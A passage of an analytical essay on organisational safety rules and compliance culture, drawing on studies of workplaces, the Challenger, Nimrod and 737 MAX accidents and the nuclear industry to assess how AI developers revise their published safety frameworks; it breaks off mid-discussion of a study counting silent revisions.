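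On their account, people write and revise rules in response to problems, which may come from outside, such as a new federal law, or from within the university. Officials revise a rule only if they notice the problem, and they have many other problems to attend to. Rules also depend on one another, so changing one can create a need to change related rules. New rules appeared more slowly as the number of existing rules grew, which doesn't fit the popular belief that bureaucracies produce rules without limit. One explanation is that each new rule deals with some of the problems that would otherwise have led to another.

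A rule's age is a poor sign of rigidity. Suppose an ordinary rule has a 10 per cent chance of revision each year. After three years, 73 per cent of such rules will still have their original wording, and half will last more than six years. By that standard, an AI developer's testing rule that has not changed since 2023 is not unusual. It is more useful to compare how often rules are revised in ordinary years and in years when something relevant changed. If the chance of revision rises from 10 to 30 per cent after such a change, the organisation is responding, although most of its rules will still look the same a year later. If the chance stays at 10 per cent, the organisation is probably revising rules on its own schedule.

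Stanford's rules mostly concerned matters such as degrees and budgets, where a bad rule is seldom dangerous. The university also had little commercial reason to weaken its rules, so frequent revision there is less suspicious than it would be at an AI developer.

### From certified plants to AI developers

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | OHSAS 18001 | AI developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
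| Who writes the rules | The trade association, with each company setting its own targets | A standards body, with each workplace writing its own procedures | Each developer |
| Who checks | The company itself | An outside certifier | Mostly the developer, with some outside evaluators |
| What happens to a company that falls short | Pressure from other chief executives | It can lose the certificate | Mostly criticism, and some legal duties that are still new |
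| How often the harm occurs | Emissions every day, serious accidents rarely | Injuries every year | The severe harms that frameworks address are too rare to count |

Responsible Care before 2002 worked most like AI developers' safety frameworks, so its failure to reduce pollution should count for more than the better results from OHSAS 18001, which had outside certifiers. AI developers' performance is harder to check than chemical companies', because nobody publishes a yearly figure for how close each AI model came to helping someone make a weapon. King and Lenox could show the gap between chemical companies' promises and their performance because the law required every plant to report its emissions, and they doubted that anyone could do such a study in most other industries.

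A single AI developer can rewrite its safety framework in weeks, whether to strengthen or weaken it. This speed is one advantage AI developers have over the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which needed the agreement of more than a hundred companies to change its codes and took over a decade to require outside certification.

The injury studies and the patent study also measure different things, so both could be right about the same company. A standard can reduce harm from familiar hazards by making people take known precautions every time. Following it can also draw effort away from looking for unknown hazards. Falling injury figures would not reflect this loss, because undiscovered hazards rarely appear in past injury records.

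## Surveys and fieldwork among the people who follow the rules

Researchers have to ask people about their rules or watch them work to learn whether a supervisor who signs a permit is considering the hazard or just completing the form. Injury records don't contain that information. In the surveys and fieldwork, workers often adapt what they do, even where managers insist on compliance, but getting the written rule changed is much harder.

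### How detailed a procedure should be

Katz-Navon, Naveh and Stern (2005), in *Safety climate in health care organizations*, asked hospital staff about their unit's safety procedures, the flow of safety information, their managers' safety practices and the priority their unit gave to safety. They then compared the answers with the number of treatment errors. Procedures that staff saw as more detailed were associated with fewer errors, but only up to a point.

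A researcher who tests only for a straight-line relationship can miss a curve like this. Suppose five units rate the detail of their procedures at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and have 9, 5, 4, 5 and 9 errors. The best straight line through these figures is flat, which suggests that detail makes no difference. Missing such curves may be one reason the studies of written rules that Adler and Borys reviewed disagreed so much.

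The curve doesn't prove that too much detail causes errors. A hospital may respond to a run of errors by writing longer procedures, in which case the errors came first. Also, the survey measured how detailed the procedures seemed to staff, and a tired nurse may find the same page more burdensome than a rested one does.

*Treatment Errors in Healthcare*, a companion study of 21 medical units, instead measured whether staff thought the procedures suited their daily work. Suitability is probably closer to what matters, since a long procedure that fits the job may be easier to follow than a short one that doesn't. But with only 21 units, even a straight-line correlation would have to reach about 0.43 before chance became an unlikely explanation, and a curve is harder to establish.

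### A rule that no miner could define

David Laurence, a mining engineer at the University of New South Wales, surveyed about 500 people at 30 mines, most of them in Queensland and New South Wales. *Modelling Safe Work Behaviour* (Laurence, 2002) reports 112 answers to a question about the "no standing zone" around a remote-controlled coal-cutting machine. Nobody may work in or pass through this zone unless someone has isolated the machine. About half of those who answered had a fair idea of the rule, but none defined it correctly.

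The marking may have been strict, since a miner who believed the zone was always forbidden would have left out the exception for an isolated machine but been in no extra danger. Still, people can't be very attached to a rule they can't state, so Merton's goal displacement probably doesn't explain these miners' behaviour. It could apply better to their managers, because Laurence rated the managers' knowledge of the rules as good and the operators' as limited.

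The operators mainly complained that there were too many rules, while managers found them too complex. Quarry workers also found them too rigid. One commenter described rigidity in the strict sense, saying that the rules on how wide to cut a tunnel were outdated because "technology has outgrown rules".

Laurence also gave each mine a score out of 100 for safe behaviour. The score accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in lost-time injury rates across all the mines, and 77 per cent across underground coal mines in New South Wales. The second figure is based on few mines, because the survey covered only about nine underground coal mines in total. Laurence counted knowing and following the rules as safe behaviour, along with spotting hazards and taking time to assess them. A high score could therefore reflect obedience, vigilance or both, so the scores can't be used to identify a compliance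 culture.

In a 2005 journal article on the research, Laurence advised managers and regulators against writing ever more rules to cover every aspect of mining. His list of what makes a rule effective includes several features that Adler and Borys would call enabling, such as flexibility, stated reasons, and workforce involvement in writing it. But it also includes making people react automatically, which is hard to combine with flexibility.

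### Rules as limits and rules as skills

In *Working to rule or working safely?* (2013), Hale and Borys sorted research on workplace safety rules since 1986 into two models. In model 1, experts design rules in advance as fixed, comprehensive limits on workers' behaviour, and managers try to suppress violations. In model 2, workers develop local, changeable rules from experience, and competence is largely the ability to adapt rules to the variety of real situations.

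Neither model is safe by itself. Dekker's (2003) *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* describes a double bind for people who work with procedures. They can follow a procedure when the situation requires something else, or depart from it and get the departure wrong. The employee who bypassed the permit system in HSE's nitrogen case made the second mistake. Telling workers to "use their judgement" after one accident and to "follow the procedure" after the next will only move them from one mistake to the other.

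Hale and Borys propose a solution that depends on how an organisation manages exceptions. They put monitoring and revision at the centre of rule management, and rely on regular, explicit discussion between workers and their immediate supervisors. If a permit form left out a nitrogen line, for instance, the crew would tell their supervisor, who would take the problem to the technical, safety and legal experts. Those experts could then amend the form, allow an exception or explain why the form was right, so the crew would not have to choose between obeying a bad form and quietly ignoring it.

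The arrangement is demanding because workers have to admit that they can't or don't follow a rule, and supervisors have to pass this on. A project that Hale co-led produced guidance for safety professionals, reported in Personnel Today, that sets out nine steps for managing rules well. But Hale and Borys offered their framework for testing in the field, and their 2013 paper gives no evidence that organisations using it are safer.

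### Adaptation that managers don't see

Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues used Hale and Borys's models to study a squadron of the Royal Netherlands Air Force with 55 staff and around 30 aircraft. For *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism* (2022), they asked twelve of the staff what made their jobs difficult and how they dealt with it. The interviewees described 33 situations in which the squadron's goals conflicted, usually because following the rules got in the way of productivity, safety or building expertise.

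In 22 of the 33 situations, staff had developed an unofficial routine to deal with the conflict. Some routines were harmless. Requests to use land for training took at least two weeks and a lot of paperwork, so staff put all the information needed on a single page. Others wrote a briefing that made the rules on the use of force easier to interpret. But twelve of the 22 routines broke a rule or guideline, and seven of those were invisible to anyone outside the squadron.

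The routines mostly made the squadron more productive. Four improved safety or security. Another four made it slightly worse, and three of those broke a rule. The researchers based these ratings on interviews, not accident counts. More worryingly, staff had tested only one routine for new risks and shared only one with other units, so the air force had learned almost nothing from the squadron's many small changes.

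The staff said they kept quiet about their adaptations because the air force emphasised compliance. If they are right, compliance culture made people hide their adaptations but didn't stop them from adapting, so nobody checked the bad adaptations or copied the good ones, and the written rules stayed the same. A manager who relied on the rulebook or the official reports would not have known that staff were adapting.

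The study can't show how common this is. The researchers chose the squadron because it seemed good at finding such solutions, and they asked specifically about difficulties, so they were likely to hear about rules getting in the way. Their coding also somewhat favoured their conclusion. They found that the air force's official approach fitted model 1 and the unofficial routines fitted model 2, but a routine that workers invent for themselves fits model 2 almost by definition.

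Workers also break rules for reasons that have little to do with conflicting goals. In *Catching them at it*, Iszatt-White (2007) spent time with road maintenance crews and distinguished major dangers that remain even when a crew follows best practice from risks that workers underestimate even though the outcomes are well known. Revising a rule would do little about an underestimated risk, because the rule may already be right.

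### Why safety tasks pile up

In 2018 the safety researcher Drew Rae and his colleagues gave the name "safety clutter" to a problem that Laurence's miners would have recognised. They defined it as procedures, documents, roles and activities that accumulate in the name of safety but "do not contribute to the safety of operational work" (quoted in Lingard, *What is safety clutter, really?*).

*Safety clutter*, by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, summarises how Rae and his colleagues think safety clutter builds up. Organisations duplicate tasks, for example with two forms that cover the same hazard. They generalise rules beyond the work that needed them, so office staff have to follow protocols meant for high-risk work in the field. They also over-specify, turning a simple precaution into a long procedure.

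These mistakes can persist because organisations add tasks more readily than they remove them. This is partly because an accident or a demand from outside often prompts people to add a task, but hardly anything prompts them to look for tasks to remove. Organisations also seem to require less evidence for adding a task than for removing one. The safety software company myosh quotes a statement that none of the organisations in the research demanded evidence before adding a safety activity. A manager who removes a useless check may also be blamed if an accident follows, but will get no credit for the hours saved.

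Small differences in the rate of removal have large effects over time. If two new sites each add six safety tasks a year, and one removes 2 per cent of its tasks each year while the other removes 10 per cent, they will have about 18 and 16 tasks after three years. After thirty years they will have about 136 and 57. The oldest AI frameworks are only three years old, so a developer's framework might not look cluttered yet even if nothing had ever been removed from it.

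A cluttered organisation changes its safety system all the time, so it doesn't look rigid in the usual sense, but it only adds to the system. Stanford's body of rules, by contrast, grew more slowly as it got larger. Accidents may explain the difference, because they put organisations under pressure to be seen doing something, even when an existing rule already covers the hazard.

It is less clear how much harm clutter does. The usual argument is that it takes time and attention away from the few controls that prevent deaths, and that workers come to equate safety with paperwork. Raheemy and colleagues held three expert focus groups and visited 11 construction sites to classify clutter. They accept that a direct causal link with serious injuries needs more evidence.

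Clutter is also hard to identify, because a check that prevents one death in twenty years will seem useless to almost everyone who performs it. Surgeons could easily regard introducing themselves by name as clutter, but it is part of a checklist that probably prevents some complications. Raheemy and colleagues distinguish tasks that have little value in themselves from tasks that would be useful if better designed or delivered. Cutting a task of the second kind could remove a real protection, so construction companies' reluctance to cut tasks, which Lingard reports, is sometimes rational.

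### Strict rules that people could change

At the New United Motor Manufacturing plant (NUMMI), a joint venture between Toyota and General Motors in California, detailed written instructions set out every step of each assembly job. Paul Adler, Barbara Goldoftas and David Levine (1999) studied how the plant switched to new models, when such rules ought to cause the most trouble. They found that the plant was far above the industry average in both efficiency and flexibility.

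Adler and his colleagues attribute this partly to "metaroutines", standard procedures for changing other procedures. Workers could propose a better way to do a job, and the plant had a set method for assessing the proposal and rewriting the instructions. Some workers left the line to prepare for the new model while others kept building the old one, so the same people did not have to follow the rules and redesign them at once. The researchers add that this depended on training, trust and leadership, and a company that copied only the procedures might not get the same result.

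In 1993 California's workplace safety regulator cited NUMMI for paying too little attention to ergonomics (the physical strain of the jobs) when it introduced a new model. The plant then changed its approach, and the next model change went much better for workers. NUMMI was excellent at revising its rules, but it had revised them mainly to improve quality and speed until the regulator and complaints from the workforce pushed it to address injuries as well.

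Ruthanne Huising and Susan Silbey (2011) studied laboratories at an American research university, where scientists worked under detailed environmental and safety regulations but their experiments varied too much for anyone to follow every rule perfectly. The safety staff who handled this best accepted that some gap between rule and practice was inevitable and tried to keep it small. They asked scientists what they were doing, drew on the knowledge of people in many jobs, and worked out practical compromises that stayed close to the regulations.

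Both cases are evidence that strict rules and adaptation can coexist, but the kind of adaptation differed. NUMMI changed its instructions, so a new worker would learn the improved method. The laboratory staff mostly adjusted their practice around rules they had no power to rewrite, and their success depended on a few people's skill and relationships.

NUMMI attracted researchers because it performed so well. The case can therefore show that discipline and flexibility are compatible, but not how often companies manage both. Researchers also usually need permission to enter a workplace, and an organisation with something to hide has good reason to refuse. In the Dutch study, the lead author worked at air force headquarters, which probably helped her understand the squadron but could also have made staff more careful about what they admitted.

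### Interviews with AI developers' staff

Most interviews about responsible AI, or work on problems such as biased or unfair systems, date from before developers had safety frameworks. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people who did this work in industry. Many said their organisations acted mainly when outside pressure forced them to, and that staff got little credit for the work under their companies' performance measures.

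Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. They found that policies, practices and outcomes did not match, much as Bromley and Powell would expect. The workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and they found it hard to express ethics in the metrics that managers rewarded. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. These conditions made it risky for individual workers to raise concerns.

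The people in these interviews worked in almost the opposite conditions to Merton's bureaucrats. They had too little job security rather than too much, and their companies reorganised too often for anyone to grow attached to a rule. If the staff who apply safety frameworks work in similar conditions, decoupling is a bigger danger than devotion to the written text. It is uncertain whether they do, because a safety framework can delay a launch in a way that ethics principles rarely could, which may give its staff more power.

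In 2025 and 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable study of the people who apply these frameworks. Apart from one insider's account of Anthropic's framework, outsiders know the frameworks mainly from what the companies publish. The teams are small, so even an anonymous interviewee might be easy to identify.

Survey researchers can ask people whether they have broken a rule without finding out who has. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 60 out of 100 people say yes, about 50 of them did so because of the coin. The other 10 came from the 50 or so who answered truthfully, so roughly 20 per cent have broken the rule. With 100 people, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way, and it is wider for smaller groups, so the method is nearly useless for a team of thirty.

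Laurence's question about the no standing zone would work better in a small team, because nobody has to confess to answer it. A researcher could ask the engineers at OpenAI who test models for biological risk to say what counts as "High", and compare their answers with the published definition. The researcher could then ask when the framework last hindered good testing, whom they told, and whether anyone changed the text.

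## Accident investigations

The commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger could make NASA hand over its records and could question its engineers in public, whereas researchers who interview staff learn only what people will admit. Inquiries like this give the most detailed evidence available of how an organisation came to accept a danger. Three of them concern organisations that had completed their safety procedures: NASA, which lost Challenger in 1986; the Royal Air Force (RAF), which lost a Nimrod patrol aircraft in 2006; and Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. Between them, these organisations failed in three ways that need different remedies: they followed rules that no longer suited their circumstances, departed from rules that did, and wrote documents to satisfy a requirement.

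### How damage became a standard

The shuttle's two booster rockets were stacks of steel cases. Two rubber O-rings at each joint kept the hot gas in, the second as a backup for the first. On 28 January 1986 the rings in one joint failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts.

The design of the space shuttle's boosters assumed that hot gas would never touch the O-rings sealing their joints. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes how she used more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents to reconstruct what engineers did when gas did reach the rings. When they found damage after a flight, they recorded it as a possible danger, analysed it and formally accepted the risk. Once the shuttle had flown again and returned safely, the accepted damage became the baseline for judging the next anomaly. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance,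 the gradual acceptance of a departure from a safety norm because no accident has followed it.

The flight records published by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident show how the baseline moved:

- In November 1981, on the second flight, gas ate 0.053 inches into a ring. The next flight had no damage, and engineers thought they had fixed the problem.
- In February 1984 rings in two joints eroded. Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches gone. NASA's top review approved the next flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".
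- In January 1985, on the coldest launch so far (53°F, or 12°C), gas got past the first ring in two of the joints between cases. Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable".
- In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. It had never sealed at all, and gas had started to erode the backup. NASA imposed a "launch constraint", and then waived it for every later flight.

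A safety check probably made damage to the rings more common. Before each flight, crews tested for leaks by pumping air between the rings. Higher pressure made the test more reliable, but it also blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. In the first nine flights, NASA found one damaged ring in the joints between cases. After it raised the test pressure in those joints to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half the flights had damage there. NASA had also changed the putty in 1983, so the pressure may not explain the whole increase. Managers at NASA and Thiokol knew the test could cause the holes.

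Twenty-four safe flights encouraged the belief that the joints were sound, much as Levitt and March's idea of superstitious learning would predict. Even if every launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would happen more than a third of the time.

### Whether NASA followed its own rules

Investigators and journalists first blamed managers, who they said had broken rules to keep to the schedule. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, the Commission's view that managers had known of the hazard and failed to pass it on has dominated discussion of the accident. Vaughan held a similar view for 13 months, until she found that three of the supposed violations had followed NASA's rules exactly. The Commission was angry that a manager had "waived" the launch constraint, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document that recorded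 an extra review. The phrase "acceptable risk", which also shocked the Commission, appeared in the paperwork for every part of the shuttle because a written procedure required engineers to judge whatever risk remained.

Vaughan explains convincingly how engineers came to accept the damage, but her account can make NASA look more obedient than it was. Staff departed from rules that suited the situation. The Presidential Commission found that nobody reported the 1981 erosion at the top review before the next flight or entered it in the problem-tracking system. The booster managers also apparently broke NASA's rules by not telling their superiors about the launch constraint.

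Vaughan also plays down some of the warnings. She points out that Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, wrote in 1977 only that making "no change" to the joint was unacceptable, and later helped to change it. But in 1979 Ray drafted another memo calling Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable". She says that "catastrophe", the word Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly used in a 1985 memo, was a routine category in NASA's paperwork. But Boisjoly also wrote "loss of human life", which is hard to read as routine. Still, he asked for a team to solve the problem and did not ask NASA to stop flying.

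NASA repeatedly loosened its standard for how much damage it would accept. If managers had insisted on the original design assumption, they would have grounded the shuttle in 1981. NASA was much more rigid about how to argue for a delay. The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. They had one worrying result, from a test in which a ring at 50°F had not sprung back into contact with the metal after ten minutes. But they had prepared their charts in a hurry, and some of the charts contradicted the limit they proposed. NASA's managers attacked the analysis, and four Thiokol managers then reversed the advice without the engineers. Vaughan argues in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (2024) that everyone applied the usual decision-making rules to a situation they did not suit.

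Structural secrecy also hid the danger. At the lowest review, engineers argued for whole days over thick packs of charts, but by the top review the material had been cut to two pages and the discussion to ten minutes. In February 1985, officials at the top review were told that the damage was acceptable partly because of "redundancy", meaning the backup ring, which NASA had officially stopped counting on more than two years earlier. During the final teleconference, which linked 34 people in three places, Thiokol's engineers did not know that others on the line agreed with them and were getting ready to cancel the launch.

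In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam from the fuel tank struck its wing. Foam had hit the shuttle on earlier flights, and staff had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Vaughan reports in *System Effects* that NASA had made many of the changes recommended after Challenger, including better records of anomalies and a bigger role for engineers in reviews. But the local safety offices still got their funding from the programmes they oversaw. During Columbia's flight, engineers asked for satellite photographs of the wing, and Vaughan says a manager turned down some of the requests because they had not gone through the proper channels. Here compliance culture did block adaptation, although the manager also worried about delaying the next launch and thought nobody could repair the wing.

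### A safety case that nobody used

The RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a pipe that carried very hot air. The fuel and the pipe had been dangerously close together for decades because of the original design and later modifications.

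Between 2001 and 2005 the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had compiled a safety case for the Nimrod for the Ministry of Defence, and the work should have exposed this hazard. Haddon-Cave found that the company had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified, while giving the ministry the impression that the job was finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had not checked the safety case properly but supported signing it off. The safety case listed the risk of fire in that part of the aircraft, but nobody had assessed it competently.

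Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for 30 years. People who assume this will treat a safety case as a way to write down what they already believe. He also blamed years of cost-cutting and reorganisation at the ministry, which had distracted people from airworthiness. If he was right, too much organisational change, rather than too little, contributed to the accident.

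The people who produced the Nimrod's safety case were supposed to assess every hazard, but most hazards were still unresolved when the ministry accepted the work. They had failed to comply, even though the safety case looks like a clear example of compliance culture. An auditor would have exposed this by counting the open entries. The same check could not have caught NASA's mistake about the O-rings, because NASA's engineers had done the analysis and recorded their reasons for accepting the risk.

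Haddon-Cave wanted future safety cases to be shorter, easier to understand, and written by the people who operate the equipment. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that authors would begin by looking for danger. A good safety case might not have saved XV230, since someone would still have had to pay for modifications or restrict flying. But he considered it the best chance of preventing the accident.

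### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of false readings from a sensor. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises how this happened. Boeing modified an old design because a new one would have taken longer, cost more, and required airlines to pay for extra simulator training. MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing then gave it more control over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor, and someone judged each change acceptable.

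The 737 MAX case resembles that of the O-rings, but the aircraft had an outside regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. In its final report of September 2020, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that some of these employees knew about serious problems and did not tell the FAA. In 2012, for example, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. Boeing also delivered most of the aircraft with a warning light that didn't work, although the light was part of the approved design, and waited more than a year to tell the FAA and the airlines.

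The committee accepted that the aircraft had met the FAA's rules, and took this as proof that the rules were inadequate. But many of the failures it describes would have been failures under almost any rules. For example, a regulator can't judge a hazard properly if the people acting for it withhold a test result.

Official reviewers disagreed about the FAA's delegation of certification work to Boeing employees. A panel of aviation regulators from several countries reported in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it properly, and that there were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees doing this work. A committee advising the US Department of Transportation defended delegation in January 2020, and doubted that certifying the 737 MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have made it safer. The Department's inspector general again found weaknesses in the FAA's oversight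 in 2021. These views are compatible if delegation works only where employees can report bad news without being punished by their managers.

By 2024 Boeing had adopted a formal safety management system. An expert panel appointed by the FAA found that Boeing's procedures were complex and changed so often that they confused staff. Many employees could not say how the safety rules were supposed to work. Bromley and Powell's theory of means-ends decoupling predicts this kind of constant revision.

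| Accident | Following rules that no longer fitted | Departing from rules that did fit | Writing documents to satisfy a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Managers demanded firm numbers before they would delay a launch, in cold that no launch had experienced | Booster managers did not report the launch constraint to their superiors | Little sign of this, since the engineers took their analyses seriously |
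| Nimrod XV230 | Not the main problem | The ministry and its adviser accepted a safety case with most hazards unresolved | The safety case itself |
| 737 MAX | Boeing used a standard assumption about how fast pilots react | Employees acting for the FAA kept back what they knew | Boeing described MCAS in ways that made it look less new than it was |

### Drift towards the boundary

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered a general explanation of such accidents in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured work as moving within a space bounded by bankruptcy, unmanageable workload and accidents. Managers push work away from bankruptcy, and staff look for ways to do it with less effort. Both pressures constantly push work towards the accident boundary, which is also the hardest to see.

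Several layers of protection can hide how close that boundary is. Suppose a plant has three independent safeguards, each of which fails on 1 occasion in 20, and a dangerous situation arises four times a year. All three safeguards will fail together about once in 2,000 years. If one department lets its safeguard lapse because the other two are there, the plant can expect an accident about once a century, and probably nobody will notice the difference. If a second department makes the same decision, which also looks harmless to the people making it, the interval falls to five years.

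On this account, drift can happen without a compliance culture, or even a bad safety culture. Rasmussen doubted that campaigns to make people follow the rules would work for long, because the pressures remain. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people learn to work near it. This is good advice where people can practise recovering from mistakes, as pilots do in simulators. It is harder to apply to a hazard such as a biological weapon, where nobody knows exactly where the boundary is.

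Drift is also easy to see in hindsight. Any organisation that has changed its work over ten years has moved in some direction, and after an accident that direction will seem obvious. Rasmussen's theory would be easier to test if investigators measured the distance to the boundary before an accident. NASA did something like this when it compared erosion of up to 0.090 inches with a ring that still sealed at 0.095 inches of erosion.

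### The argument that AI developers are drifting

Barkett and colleagues apply these ideas to AI developers. They take Challenger, the 737 MAX and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, and identify four mechanisms:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, until people who want to delay have to prove the danger.
- False assurance from prior success leads people to treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. In AI, this means trusting a test because the models that passed it have caused no catastrophe so far.
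- Structural secrecy keeps what safety staff know from reaching the people who decide.
- Erosion of independent oversight leaves companies judging themselves, as AI developers mostly do. Barkett and colleagues compare this to Boeing certifying its own aircraft.

They conclude that an organisation can complete every safety process "in full compliance" and still cause a catastrophe, so adding more rules is unlikely to be enough. They recommend giving safety staff a reporting line that product managers can't override, paying outside evaluators from independent funds, and requiring positive evidence of safety before each stage of a release.

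Their cases support the claim about full compliance less well than they suggest. Challenger comes closest, but even there managers broke reporting rules. In their own account of Three Mile Island, operators relied on informal workarounds until practice had moved far from the written procedures. At Boeing, people withheld information that the FAA needed. Better compliance would have helped in both of these cases. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes a more modest claim that fits the evidence better. Incentives can lead people to carry out risk management as an end in itself, so that it no longer reduces the risk.

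For AI companies, Barkett and colleagues rely mainly on the public statements of safety researchers who resigned, on how the companies are organised, and on OpenAI's report about the Hugging Face attack. They acknowledge that this evidence is also consistent with organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. To tell learning from drift, they sensibly propose checking whether revisions to frameworks follow new safety information or competitors' moves. They also expect learning to qualify or strengthen capability thresholds and drift to make the rules more permissive. This is a less reliable test, because learning can also loosen a rule.

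A larger difficulty is that all three cases Barkett and colleagues studied ended in disaster. They chose these cases because the records are so complete, and they accept that the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in failure. Suppose 10 out of 200 hazardous plants have a serious accident, and inquiries find drift at 9 of the 10. If 180 of the 200 plants were drifting, the accident rate was 5 per cent among both the drifting plants and the others, so drift made no difference. If only 60 were drifting, 15 per cent of them had an accident, compared with less than 1 per cent of the rest, so drift was extremely dangerous. The ten inquiry reports would read the same in both situations, because nobody investigates the 190 plants that had no serious accident.

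Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalised deviance in every industry examined, from rail to healthcare. This shows that such drift is widespread, but if it is also common in organisations that never have an accident, it does less to explain why others have them.

Inquiries provide much stronger evidence about mechanism. They can establish who knew what and when, which rule applied, and whether anyone proposed changing it. A survey can't show that NASA cited a backup ring it had officially stopped relying on, and injury statistics can't show that most of a safety case's entries were unresolved. A single case like Challenger disproves the idea that careful, well-documented analysis guarantees safety.

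### Organisations that adapted under strict rules

Vaughan tried to address the selection problem by studying an organisation that stayed safe. American air traffic control had as little money to spare and as many rules as NASA. Vaughan found that controllers routinely adjusted national procedures to suit local airspace, and from the 1990s they also had a legal right to take part in designing new systems. When three radar facilities around Boston began moving into one building in 2004, the controllers couldn't hear one another and supervisors couldn't reach them quickly enough. A group of controllers, managers and union representatives redesigned the room and redivided the airspace. The comparison with NASA is suggestive, but air traffic controllers handle familiar aircraft thousands of times a day, while every shuttle flight was partly an experiment. That difference alone could explain much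 of the gap in safety.

The American nuclear industry is a better test, because it changed after an accident of its own. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, reported in 1979 that the industry had come to equate meeting regulations with being safe, which is close to the definition of compliance culture. It also found that a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, much as one did at Three Mile Island. Engineers had written memos about what operators should learn from the Davis-Besse incident, but the operators at Three Mile Island were never told.

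Within months of the accident, the power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how it worked. Teams that included staff from other companies visited each plant and graded it, and chief executives heard the grades in front of their peers. INPO also collected reports of minor incidents from every plant, worked out which ones mattered, told the other plants what to change, and checked on its next visit that they had. This gave the industry a strict procedure for revising its own practices, much like the metaroutines at the NUMMI car plant. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s.

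INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the government regulator also tightened its rules after 1979 and there was no comparison group. INPO also depended on that regulator. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO complained privately for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator shut the plant because operators were sleeping on duty. The company's leaders left only after that shutdown and a damning letter from INPO to the board. In Responsible Care, the chemical industry's less successful programme, chief executives also pressed one another, but at first there were no inspectors.

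Even this system missed a clear case of drift. Staff at Davis-Besse had grown used to boric acid deposits on the reactor lid, and neither INPO nor the regulator made them find the source. In 2002 repair workers discovered that the acid had eaten through the thick steel of the lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the reactor's pressure. The lining held, so Davis-Besse is one of the few well-documented cases of drift that did not end in disaster.

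## What the published revisions of AI safety frameworks show

AI developers publish successive versions of their safety frameworks, so outsiders can see how the standards change without waiting for an accident inquiry. *Silent Revision*, a September 2026 paper by Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, makes this comparison for twelve developers. The companies that revised their frameworks changed more than half of their existing commitments and loosened about three for every one they tightened. This is evidence against the idea that AI companies cling to their rules. It is less clear that they tried to hide the loosening.

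### How Zhu counted the changes

Zhu collected every public version of the twelve frameworks, along with whatever each company published to explain its revisions. The study counts as a commitment any statement in which the company undertakes to do something, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". Zhu compared the commitments in each old version with those in the new one and classified each as unchanged, stronger, weaker, removed, moved to another document, or new. A language model helped with the first sorting, which produced 710 entries across twelve revisions.

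Zhu counts only material changes, such as replacing "will" with "may", and ignores changes such as renumbering a section. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is material because the list defines what the commitment covers, but dropping an example after "such as" is not. If a commitment gets stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counts it as weaker.

Zhu then classifies each change by what someone would learn from reading only the company's own account of the revision. A change counts as announced if that reader would learn that a commitment had changed and in which direction, and as silent if the account doesn't even point to the right group of commitments. Zhu calls one of Microsoft's changes partly announced. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months about improving its framework, and now promises one at least every twelve. Its change log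 mentions "adjusting" the schedule, so a reader would learn that the interval had changed but not that it had doubled.

OpenAI's revision of April 2025 shows how the sums work. The earlier beta version contained 41 commitments. OpenAI kept 9 of them without material change, strengthened 2, and weakened, removed or moved 30. It also added 10, which makes 42 material changes:

- OpenAI announced 18. Its change log includes, for instance, the clause on rivals that release dangerous models without comparable safeguards.
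- It partly announced 14.
- It was silent about 10. The beta version had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to models for testing. Version 2 leaves outside testing to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the twelve items in the change log mentions this.

Zhu calculates two silent revision rates from these numbers:

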